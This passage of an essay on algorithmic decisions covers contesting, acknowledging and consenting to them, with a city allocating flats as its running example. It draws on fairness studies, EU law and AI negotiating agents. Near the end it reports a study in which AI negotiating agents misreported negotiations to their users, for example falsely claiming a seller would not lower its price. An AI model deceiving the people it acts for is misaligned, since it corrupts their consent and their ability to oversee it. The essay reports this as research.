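
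The appeal improved perceived voice less than its effect on procedural fairness suggests. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Kim's chance to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could contest the initial decision, and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new decider. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome in the same three conditions were −1.69, −1.21 and −1.30. Even with a right of appeal, people thought on balance that Kim had little say and little influence.

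The appeal had by far its largest effect on the question of whether Kim could get the decision corrected, where it accounted for 46% of the variation. That was one of seven questions in the procedural fairness score, so part of the improvement in the score shows only that participants had read about the appeal.

The study also could not show how people react when an appeal fails. Kim never used the right to appeal, nobody in the study lost money, and Yurrita and colleagues did not ask whether participants would accept the refusal. They mention earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues in which no appeal design improved people's views of fairness. As with a first hearing, people may find the right to appeal attractive only until they use it without success.

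### Revoking a decision or doing better next time

A bank that explains why it refused a loan usually tells the applicant what to change. It might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change in the facts that would have produced another result. The advice may be useful, but a bank that gives it assumes that the refusal was right.

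Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses of such explanations. Recourse helps a person get a better decision in future, while contestability gives them information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. In recourse, the person accepts the original decision as sound and cooperates with the institution. In contestability, the two are opponents, and the institution may prefer that the person never finds a mistake in the decision.

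A single explanation cannot be expected to help people both improve their chances and contest a decision, because the two uses require different facts. A rejected job applicant can act on the news that one more internship would have led to an interview. To contest the rejection, they need to know whether they would have got the interview if they had been white. Recourse methods ignore race because people can't change it, so the explanation that helps the applicant improve leaves out the fact that would win the challenge.

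Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected by employers for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. If the software would have offered him an interview for a better score, that would support a challenge, but he also needed to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. He had job reports showing that his illness had not affected his performance, but another applicant with the same score and explanation might not.

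The number of comparisons to check also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. If each characteristic has two possible values, testing two characteristics takes three comparisons and testing ten takes 1,023. An institution that chooses which comparisons to disclose can choose harmless ones. Huang and Grote suggest that people should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions.

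They set a fairly low bar for a challenge. A person needs enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review but does not have to prove that the decision was wrong. This matters because the burden falls on the person who lost, who often has little time and no technical knowledge. The institution must show that its model is reliable in general, but a reliable model can still be wrong about one household.

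If a city tells a southern family that two more years on the waiting list would have got it a flat, it has given the family recourse. But if the city has lost the records of four years the family already waited, the advice is harmful, because it encourages the family to keep waiting when it has already waited long enough. Working out how different inputs would change the decision does not show which recorded input is false.

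### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard explanations are weak evidence of a wrong decision, even when they look suspicious. Suppose a rejected applicant finds that the bank would have accepted somebody almost identical. Similar people should generally get similar decisions, so one of the two decisions looks wrong, but it may be the other person's acceptance. It may also be that neither is wrong, for instance if one applicant is 17 and the other is 18 and old enough to sign a contract.

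They identify three kinds of evidence that should move an institution by its own standards:

- Incorrect information: the software used a false fact about the person, and the true one would have changed the decision.
- Overruling evidence: the software ignored a relevant fact that would have changed the decision. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes or the version history of an essay.
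- Predictive multiplicity: equally good models disagree about the person.

Developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. For example, a city might train 100 equally accurate models to estimate which households most need a flat, and 30 of them would house a certain family while 70 would not. Given the facts the models use, only one answer can be right for that family. If the right answer is yes, 70 models are wrong, and if it is no, 30 are wrong, so at least 30% are wrong about this family.

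In general, the chance that a model picked at random from such a set is wrong about a person is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares. The proof assumes the facts about the person are correct. The result shows that the refusal depended partly on choices nobody can defend, a weakness that a refusal by all 100 models would not have. The result does not show that this family should have a flat, since the 70 may be right.

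A bank can respond to an appeal by lending to one more customer, but a city with 40 flats cannot house every family whose result is uncertain. The 40th household's success may be as doubtful as the 41st household's rejection, and if the city gives in to the one that complains, it rewards complaining. A lottery among the borderline households would treat them alike, though it would not satisfy a family that believes its need is greater.

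Incorrect information is a much stronger ground for appeal. If a southern family would have ranked in the top 40 had its file not been lost, the household in 40th place has its flat only because of that error. To find this out, the family needs to see the data the software used and test the model with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people access to both the data and the model.

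A household that speaks before the decision can supply facts that the model lacks. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a decider who considers more of the relevant facts makes no more mistakes on average than one who considers fewer. This is a reason to hear people even if hearings do nothing for their feelings. But it depends on the office using what it hears, and Freiesleben and colleagues concede that answering every submission could be expensive.

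An appeal on any of the three grounds is judged by the institution's own standard. A family can use these grounds to show that the city misapplied a rule based on waiting time, but a family that thinks the city should rank by need has to argue with the council instead. People also have to notice a loss before they can contest it. Anthropic employees with the weaker bargaining agents rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, so they would have had no reason to complain.

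### Explanation and review in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless a contract requires them, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises them. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under the third, which is relevant to a city that ranks households under a housing statute, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

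The three safeguards correspond roughly to a human reviewer, voice after the decision, and contestability. The right to contest is the least developed of them. Legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, quoted by Freiesleben and colleagues, call it "barely articulated" in the regulation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it should include access to the three kinds of evidence, because people can't effectively contest a decision without them. Companies could reply that this would expose their trade secrets and require them to train many models instead of one. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the burden could be significant, but question whether an organisation that cannot support a challenge should automate the decision at all.

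The main limit of Article 22 is the word "solely." If an official really reviews each case, the article doesn't apply, and neither does its right to contest the decision. The European Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice. The same reasoning might apply to a housing official who signs whatever list the software produces. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet, the court connected a person's right to an explanation with the ability to challenge the decision.

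Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that Article 22 misses. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human was involved, as *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public assistance. The last of these probably covers the 40 flats.

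Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision reviewed or revoked, so it helps someone who already has a way to challenge the decision under the GDPR or national law.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in the AI Act because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements for the systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

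The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the article belongs to Chapter IX of the Act and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only parts of Chapter III for these systems. But the postponed part includes the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, so an organisation might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The wording leaves room for that argument, and a court may have to settle it.

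The postponed part also includes the duties to tell people that a high-risk system played a role in decisions about them and to put competent people in charge of overseeing it. Until those duties apply, a southern household may be entitled to an explanation without the AI Act requiring the city to mention the software. Older systems intended for public authorities may get still more time, since FPF lists their deadline as August 2030. A family that asks in the meantime can learn what part the software played in its refusal, but to get the refusal reversed, it has to show that the decision was in effect fully automated or find a right of appeal in national law.

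## Acknowledgment of the people who lose

Most of the 60 households without a flat will have no grounds for appeal, because their files are complete and the city has applied its rule correctly. But they still have nowhere to live. The city can at least acknowledge them by showing that it took their claim and their loss into account.

Acknowledgment is easy to confuse with voice, explanation, apology and compensation, but a household can have any of these without it. Voice is something the household does. A family can fill in a comment box that nobody reads, and an official can acknowledge a family that never spoke up by reading its file and phoning about it. An explanation gives reasons. A printout of the ranking weights may explain a refusal completely without mentioning that two children will spend another winter in one damp room. An apology admits a wrong. The city owes one to the southern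 family whose file it lost, but it can acknowledge the loss of a family it correctly ranked 41st without admitting a wrong. Compensation pays for a loss, and the money can arrive without any message, though some payers mean it as recognition.

Being acknowledged also differs from feeling acknowledged. A warm letter may comfort a family even if nobody at the housing office noticed their circumstances, but the letter is then misleading. The experiments below mostly measure whether people feel acknowledged.

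### A letter, a caseworker and a chatbot

A city's letter refusing a family housing might mention their two children, their single room and their six years on the waiting list. If the ranking used those facts, the letter is fair evidence that the city considered the family's claim, even if software filled in the details. If the ranking used only waiting time, mentioning the children and the room misleads the family. In both cases, listing these circumstances acknowledges the family's claim but not what they lose by being refused.

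A caseworker who has no power over the decision can still listen to a family and show that she has noticed them, but she cannot make the city consider their claim. Her listening becomes the city's acknowledgment only if it has an official result, such as a note in the file that officials must consider next year.

The family may feel better in either case, but she can't rely on it. *Will citizens take no for an answer?* (Esaiasson, 2010) reports two experiments in which people read about an official whose conduct varied while the refusal stayed the same. The official's actual conduct affected whether they accepted the decision, but much less than whether they felt fairly treated.

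The chatbot offers the weakest acknowledgment. If it says "I'm sorry you didn't get a flat" to anyone who reports a refusal, the sentence is no evidence that the city noticed this family, because the same words would appear if the office had lost the file. It isn't an apology either, since nobody is admitting a wrong. A chatbot that truthfully told the family an official had reread its file on Tuesday would give them evidence that the city had noticed them.

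### Politicians who listened

The political scientist David Easton wrote in 1965 that people whose demands fail will be less discontented if they know they are not being "neglected or ignored". In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017) tested this on 975 Swedish adults. Participants read that politicians were about to make it easier for foreigners to stay in Sweden permanently. They gave their own opinion and guessed what most citizens thought.

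The researchers then randomly varied whether the politicians went ahead and what they had done beforehand. In one version, there had been no significant public debate. In another, the public had debated the proposal and the politicians had followed the debate closely. In the third, the politicians had also explained their thinking. Participants answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The table gives the effect of each factor in points, with the others held constant. An asterisk marks effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

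| | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the decision one wanted | 3.05 | 5.16 | 3.25 |
| Politicians listened | 1.21 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Politicians listened and explained | 1.00 | 0.33* | 1.32 |
| Politicians followed majority opinion | −0.06* | −0.21* | 0.18* |

Listening had more than a third as much effect on compliance and trust as getting one's way, but only about a ninth as much on satisfaction. Following the majority seemed to help, but it had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for people's tendency to think most citizens agree with them. Explaining added little to the effect of listening. The experiment can't show what explaining does alone, because no group read about politicians who explained without listening.

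The estimated effect of listening may be too high. The versions with attentive politicians also had a lively public debate, which the comparison version lacked, and people may have been responding to the debate. The researchers also deliberately made the politicians' attentiveness obvious.

Even so, people who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than people who didn't, although both groups had read the same account of how the politicians behaved. Listening raised that rating by only about 1.5 points.

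Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson then followed a real dispute in an affluent Swedish suburb, where the council wanted to save money by reorganising schools, affecting nearly 700 children. They surveyed 214 parents who had signed a petition against the plan, before and after the decision. The council compromised by including fewer schools, which gave about half the protesters what they wanted. Before the decision, 95% of the parents disliked the plan. Afterwards, 47% were satisfied and 53% were still unhappy. All had watched the same politicians go through the same process, but the satisfied parents rated the politicians about 1.7 points more responsive, after adjusting for the parents' earlier ratings.

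The researchers read this as bias among the losers, and it probably is, in part. But they did not record whose schools the council had spared. They used satisfaction as a proxy for winning, and a parent might have been satisfied because the council had listened. One of the three questions about responsiveness also asked whether the politicians had tried to accommodate citizens' wishes, and a parent whose child's school was still on the list had some reason to give a low mark on that question.

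The housing office has to make its acknowledgment visible to the families. Officials could read all 60 files carefully and still find that many of the families don't believe they did.

### After an unpopular decision

Most research on fair procedure covers only what happens up to the decision. In *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) identify four choices an authority faces afterwards: how to announce the decision, how to explain it, whether to give people a say, and whether to reduce the harm.

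*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), the researchers' summary in Swedish, describes two experiments that tested their ideas on a fictional school closure. In one, 2,911 people read about the closure as members of the public, and half of them imagined a friend with a child at the school. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own children went there. Participants gave their first reaction, then read an account of the process and said how far they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision-makers.

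The imagined parents were harder to win over than the public, as the researchers had expected, but the results for them clearly supported the hypotheses. They reacted better when the authority told them directly instead of through the media, when it explained how the closure would affect the quality of teaching, and when it let parents help decide how to carry it out. This was true whether or not the authority had consulted parents beforehand. The researchers also recommend softening the damage, for instance by making sure a village that loses its school still has somewhere to meet, but their summary of the results covers only the other three options.

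The school closed in every version, so the experiments offer no comparison with keeping it open. De Fine Licht and colleagues caution that real political decisions differ from written stories. Still, their findings suggest that a city that handled applications badly can do something about it after the list is drawn up. It could phone the 60 households before the list goes online and let them help decide how it runs temporary housing. The researchers say officials often point to earlier reports or insist that the process is over instead, and explain themselves only when angry residents summon them.

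Their package combines acknowledgment with explanation and voice. Telling people directly is the part closest to acknowledgment alone, because it gives them no new reasons or influence.

### Being reduced to a number

People who object to algorithmic decisions often complain that the software treats them as a set of numbers. The best-known evidence comes from before most people had used a chatbot that could respond to what they wrote.

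For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city while they read about automated decisions that had gone against somebody, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion or a frozen bank account. The title comes from a participant who objected to an applicant being judged by other people's success rate. Another said sarcastically of a rejected promotion, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Others disliked the lack of any chance to negotiate. But some accepted a refusal when the explanation told the applicant what to change, and one thought it made no sense to judge a computer's fairness.

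Some of the explanations made things worse. They gave exact cut-offs and weights, and one woman found the precision itself "mean". A full explanation can therefore leave a person feeling less acknowledged than before.

The researchers could not follow this up in their two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people. They had planned to adapt standard questions about respectful treatment, but people in early testing found the questions hard to apply to a computer. The experiments therefore covered only explanation, procedure and outcome.

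In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon split the complaint into two parts. People think software turns qualities into numbers and then judges those numbers without their context. In one experiment, 199 American adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workers. They rated the fairness of the process 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

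In another study, 197 students read about a performance review that included a video in which employees put their year in context. They agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number" when an algorithm watched the video (4.80) than when a manager did (4.03).

The gap was much smaller in a real workplace. Researchers asked 1,654 employees of a private university, who knew that changes to personnel procedures were coming, to rate the fairness of a possible new process for promotions, layoffs and pay. Ratings averaged 3.52 when a human team decided and 3.35 when an algorithm did. The criteria mattered slightly more. Employees gave 3.58 to a process based on leadership, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 to one based on profitability, hours and completed projects. They preferred the first set of criteria whether a team or an algorithm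 decided.

That last result is relevant to housing because a clerk with a points table also reduces a family to a number, so replacing the software with the clerk would not answer the complaint. Letting the clerk make small corrections apparently wouldn't either. When 189 people read about a company's bonuses, they thought a process driven by an algorithm was less fair than one driven by people, even if staff could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%.

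Newman and colleagues treat this mainly as a worry about accuracy, because people expect the algorithm to miss something. A city could address that worry by collecting better facts. But some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed objected to having a machine judge a person at all, and more data would not help with that.

### Whether a machine can acknowledge anyone

Ranking software can record that a family has two children sharing a room and move the family up the list. In a limited sense, it takes the family's claim into account. It is much less clear that it can treat the family's loss as mattering. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a dispute about this. Some writers hold that AI has no feelings to share and no real wish to relieve suffering, so its sympathy is fake and possibly deceptive. Others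 think what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted.

When a city allocates flats, part of this dispute doesn't need to be settled first, because the city decides and uses the software to rank people and write to them. A message can convey the city's acknowledgment whether an official or a model writes it, as long as somebody responsible did what the message describes. The case is harder when nobody at the city looks at any file, because then only the software could notice the people who lose.

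Several experiments have tested how people respond to sympathy from a machine. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), people wrote about a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply. The researchers separately varied who wrote the reply and who the participant thought had written it. Replies from AI made people feel more heard than replies from humans, but an AI label made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were true.

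In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. An earlier version, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, includes an experiment in which people could have an AI reply at once or wait for a human. Some were willing to wait up to two years. They were willing to wait just as long for a human who would only read their story and send nothing back. For those people, much of the value apparently came from somebody knowing what had happened to them, which is close to what acknowledgment means here.

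The label effect may not be large. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice about a quarter of a standard deviation more empathic when it was labeled as human rather than AI. Advice credited to a human working with AI was not rated more empathic than advice credited to AI alone. A city that has an official edit the chatbot's letters, and discloses this, may therefore gain little from the official's work.

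Wenger and colleagues let people choose between replies accurately labeled "HUMAN" or "AI". Participants in three of the four studies imagined situations such as a father's sudden death, and those in the fourth used their own experiences. They chose human replies more often, yet rated the AI replies higher, felt more heard by them and thought more effort had gone into them. Each person rated only the replies they had picked, so people who were already open to AI supplied more of the AI ratings.

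These findings don't transfer easily to a family refused a flat. In the experiments, the sympathy came from a stranger who had done the participant no harm. The family may react quite differently to sympathy from the office that has just turned it down, which the experiments did not test. People in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiments felt most heard when AI wrote the reply and they believed a human had. A city that wanted contented losers at the lowest cost would therefore be tempted to use a chatbot and hide it, and people's feeling of being noticed would then depend on deception.

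### A cheap substitute for a flat

Acknowledgment costs far less than housing, and software lowers the cost further, since a model can write 60 sympathetic letters in a few seconds. A city that does it well may therefore feel less pressure to build. The table from the immigration experiment gives this objection some support. Listening raised trust and willingness to comply about twice as much as it raised satisfaction with the decision. Trust and compliance mainly benefit the authority, while the people who lost were left nearly as unhappy with the result.

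One reply is that acknowledging the losers matters to the winners too. The 40 households that got flats may need the office again, and they can see from how it treats the others what to expect if they lose next time. In the immigration experiment, the researchers found little sign that the effect of listening depended on whether people got their way, so winners seem to have valued being listened to as well.

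Authorities also have to deal with the same people later. A study described by the University of Gothenburg found that the leading party in Swedish municipalities lost voters where it closed schools, and even where it proposed closures and then withdrew them. This is only indirect evidence about acknowledgment, because these voters may have been punishing the party for threatening to close schools rather than for how politicians had treated them.

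The reply works better when acknowledgment commits the city to something. If a letter records that a family has waited six years in one room, and next year's ranking has to take that into account, the family can hold the city to the record. It could not do that with a letter that only expressed regret.

Acknowledgment is also a poor way to quiet people who think they have been cheated, as Skitka's argument about moral mandates would suggest. In Esaiasson's experiments on officials' conduct, people who believed they had a moral right to a better result were less likely to accept the refusal, however the official treated them. A sympathetic phone call gives a southern family no reason to stop asking the office to correct the loss of its file.

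## Consent, and agreements made by AI agents

The housing office can listen to a family and phone it about its loss without the family agreeing to anything. Consent goes further than voice or acknowledgment because it changes what other people are allowed to do. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient without her agreement may be committing assault. If the 60 losing households had truly consented to the list, the city would have a much stronger answer to their complaints.

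### Conditions of a valid agreement

Philosophers have worked out the conditions of consent most fully for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines it as agreement by someone who is informed, able to make the decision, and acting voluntarily. Some writers add that the person needs an acceptable alternative. Suppose the housing office asks all 100 households to sign a form accepting the software's ranking as final, and strikes anyone who refuses off the list. The conditions would apply like this:

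- Information: the household knows what it is agreeing to. One legal standard is whatever a reasonable person would want to know, which here would surely include the fact that some southern files are missing.
- Capacity: the person signing can understand and weigh the decision. An applicant with severe dementia may sign without being able to do either.
- Voluntariness: nobody gets the signature by threatening to make the household seriously worse off than it is or should be. Some ethicists also worry about offers so attractive that they cloud judgement, a concern that applies when a government pays a community to take an unwanted facility.
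- Acceptable alternative: the household could refuse and still have somewhere tolerable to live.

Philosophers disagree most about whether voluntary consent requires a decent alternative. Some writers think a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial agrees involuntarily, because none of his options is decent. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with horrible side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks her doctor is wrong to give it to her. The bioethicists Miller and Wertheimer suggest asking whether the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options. The housing form fails even this easier test, because households that could once join the list and still appeal must now give up the appeal to stay on the list.

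The city may not need consent. Hospitals can legitimately run waiting lists for organs even if some patients refuse to wait their turn, since wanting the next kidney doesn't give anyone a right to it. A household that refuses to sign has no right to a flat either. If consent isn't needed, the city has to justify the list by its authority to run it and the quality of the rule.

### Agreeing to a procedure and agreeing to a result

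People consent to an act as it was described to them. A household that agrees to be ranked by years waited, as calculated from its file, has agreed in advance to lose to a family that has waited longer, but not to be ranked from an incomplete file. Consent to a procedure therefore covers its result only if the office followed the procedure it described.

Consent also differs from acceptance. A family that agrees to a lottery may be furious when it loses, but its agreement still stands. Another family may go along with a result it never agreed to. If it only keeps quiet, it is acquiescing. Silence expresses consent only where people share a convention that it does, as when a patient sees a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't object.

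Hypothetical consent is a claim about what someone would have agreed to. It can help doctors decide how to treat an unconscious patient, but the patient has not agreed to the treatment. The difference between predicted and actual consent matters for software that acts on a model of what its owner wants.

### Free exchange from a just start

The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on", but he gave actual consent more weight than most philosophers do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

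The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains his best-known example, which starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks fairest. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up $250,000 richer. The new distribution is less equal, but the fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to hand them over, and nobody else had a claim on the money. It is hard to say where injustice could have come in. If the government takes the money back to restore the original pattern, it seems the fans never really owned their quarters.

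This is the strongest case that consent can legitimate inequality, and it does not depend on anyone being content afterwards. The argument also extends easily to software. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that an authorised agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises its owner's. They are discussing access to websites, but the same reasoning covers sales. Someone who may sell a bicycle may have an agent sell it, and the inequality from a million such sales would then be as legitimate as Chamberlain's fortune.

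However, Nozick's conclusion holds only if the starting distribution is just, and he thought people should rectify holdings that came from past injustice. His argument therefore can't defend a deal between two people if one of them is rich because of an old wrong that nobody has put right.

Followers of Rawls object that the fans' agreement settles that Chamberlain gets the money, but not how much tax he owes on it. They apply justice to a society's basic rules, including taxes, and to the income people can expect over a lifetime under those rules. On this view, a 70% tax would take $175,000 of his $250,000 without violating any claim he had.

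In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (1995) tried to refute the argument as a case against socialism. He thought fans might care about equality and still buy tickets, because one person's boycott achieves nothing unless others join. Such fans might welcome a tax that limited differences in wealth, since they could then watch the game without undermining the equality they value.

Cohen also argued that a trade can fall short of justice even when nobody has cheated. *Just Transfer* (2005), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, recounts his example of someone who sells a diamond cheaply because both parties think it is glass. If the buyer later learns its value and keeps it, few people would say that justice is fully served. A defender of Nozick can reply that a just transfer has to be informed as well as voluntary, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests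 reading him. But as the blog post points out, people trade in ignorance all the time, so a principle that covers only informed trades no longer justifies the free market as a whole.

### Choosing without a decent alternative

Nozick thought a person with terrible options can still choose voluntarily. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all agree on how desirable each person is as a spouse. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but Nozick thought their marriage was voluntary because the others had the right to choose as they did. He reasoned the same way about a worker who must take a bad job or starve.

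Serena Olsaretti, another philosopher, disagrees. She thinks a choice is non-voluntary if people make it because they believe their alternatives are unacceptable, such as going without food, water or shelter. Someone who would have taken a job even if better options had been available still takes it voluntarily. On her account, a household that signs the city's form only because it would otherwise be homeless does not consent, but one that would have signed anyway does.

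Bornschein (2022) replies in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that her account would hurt the people it is meant to protect. If agreements made from necessity don't bind, very poor people can't make enforceable contracts, and few will risk lending to them. This is a good reason to enforce such agreements, but it does not show that their terms are fair. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated the legs of people who would otherwise have died. The patients' consent made the operations permissible, but it did not excuse any builder whose neglect of safety rules had caused the injuries.

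### Project Deal

The 69 employees in Project Deal consented at the start. Each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and how, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then traded without checking back with them. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

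Bioethicists call such an open-ended authorisation general consent and usually disapprove of it. They are less critical when a patient lets a doctor decide and can take the decision back at any time, which the employees could not do once trading began. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but he would probably have refused the deal if it had asked him.

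Opus 4.5 represented everyone in the real market, which produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. Only two of the three practice markets mixed it with the weaker Haiku 4.5. The table compares the two models. In its last column, "unlikely" means that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equal.

| | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | Could chance explain it? |
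|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Unlikely |
| Owners' satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | Yes |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 against 4.06 | Yes |
| Owners who ranked that model's purchases and sales higher | 17 against 11 | Yes |

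The price differences are about a fifth of the $12 median. In the real market, people sold and bought an average of 2.7 items each. At that rate, a weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14 out of a $100 budget, not counting the deals it failed to make. Anthropic warns that the price differences may be slightly overestimated, because Opus may have been better at finding promising deals.

Some owners told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not make up the difference. It had no detectable effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they got, once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. However, Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts affect how well their agents do.

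The last row covers the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would happen about a third of the time. The 11 who preferred Haiku's results may not have been mistaken, since the two agents made different deals and someone might gladly pay $2 too much for a book they wanted. Unlike ordinary customers, the participants could compare what their agents had achieved, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they answered.

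The average fairness ratings can hide unfair deals. A rating of 1 meant that a deal was unfair to one party and 7 that it was unfair to the other, so deals that were lopsided in opposite directions average out to 4. If the two ends stood for seller and buyer, an owner whose agent sold one item for too little and paid too much for another could have rated both deals unfair and still averaged 4.

### Satisfied owners and valid consent

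People's ratings can't establish valid consent, because people can be satisfied with a disadvantage they don't know about. Consent depends partly on whether they know enough about the deal. The owner of the broken bike can compare the $38 sale with her own expectations, but unless she sees the other markets, she can't compare it with the $65 that Opus got from the same buyer.

A contract isn't void just because one side had the better lawyer, and one could object that the same holds for AI agents. But clients usually choose their lawyers and have some idea what they are paying for. In the mixed markets, Anthropic assigned the agents at random, and only Anthropic knew which was which. So whoever supplies an agent has a clearer duty to disclose its quality than the other party to the deal does.

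Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that people can validly consent without understanding everything that the person asking ought to disclose. On that view, an owner who ignores a clear notice about the weaker model may still have consented to use it, but the same reasoning doesn't cover an owner who never got a notice.

The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary markets. Its participants volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and traded small things with colleagues. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it, too few to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the gap between its strong and weak ones may have changed. The experiment also had no comparison group that haggled without agents, so it can't show whether having a weak agent is worse than having no agent.

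### Approval based on an agent's report

An obvious remedy is to have the agent ask its user before closing a deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations using seven bargaining games and eight models. In some negotiations, the agent got a written description of what its user wanted and acted alone. In others, it could consult the user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The user could read the agent's messages to them but not its conversation with the other side.

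Agents won 13.7% more on average when a user was present. Users who sent only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you", gained nothing, and those who spoke only at the start gained 7.0%. Only one side in each negotiation had a user present. In the game where two players split $100, any extra money for that side came from the other, provided they reached a deal. People with time to supervise their agents could therefore gain at the expense of people without it.

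The approval was less reliable. Agents misreported the negotiation to their own users in about 13% of games, either by contradicting what had happened or by leaving out an important alternative. One pushed its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. Another told its user it would make a counteroffer, then accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system". A user who approves a deal based on such a report has agreed to it under a false description.

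The rates ranged from 1.3% of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. Cheaper models were not always worse, since GPT-5.6 Luna misreported in only 2.9% of games. Agents misled or pressured passive users in 8.6% of games, against 14.3% for users who took a full part, but passive users got no better deals. Agents that misbehaved did not get noticeably better or worse results for their users, so users could not detect the problem from the deals they got.

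Pan and colleagues used an AI judge to identify misreporting, and real people might question a suspicious report more closely than the simulated people did. Still, a person who approves each deal needs a way to check the agent's account, such as the full exchange with the other side. Liu's *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with invented clients and a scripted opponent, also supports the conclusion that an agreement does not guarantee that the agent represented its client faithfully.

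### Disclosing that one agent is weaker

Other tests suggest that the model matters more than how its owner prompts it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain deals and found that whether agents accepted loss-making contracts depended on the model's capability, not the prompt's structure. A business owner who wrote careful instructions might therefore still end up with such a contract.

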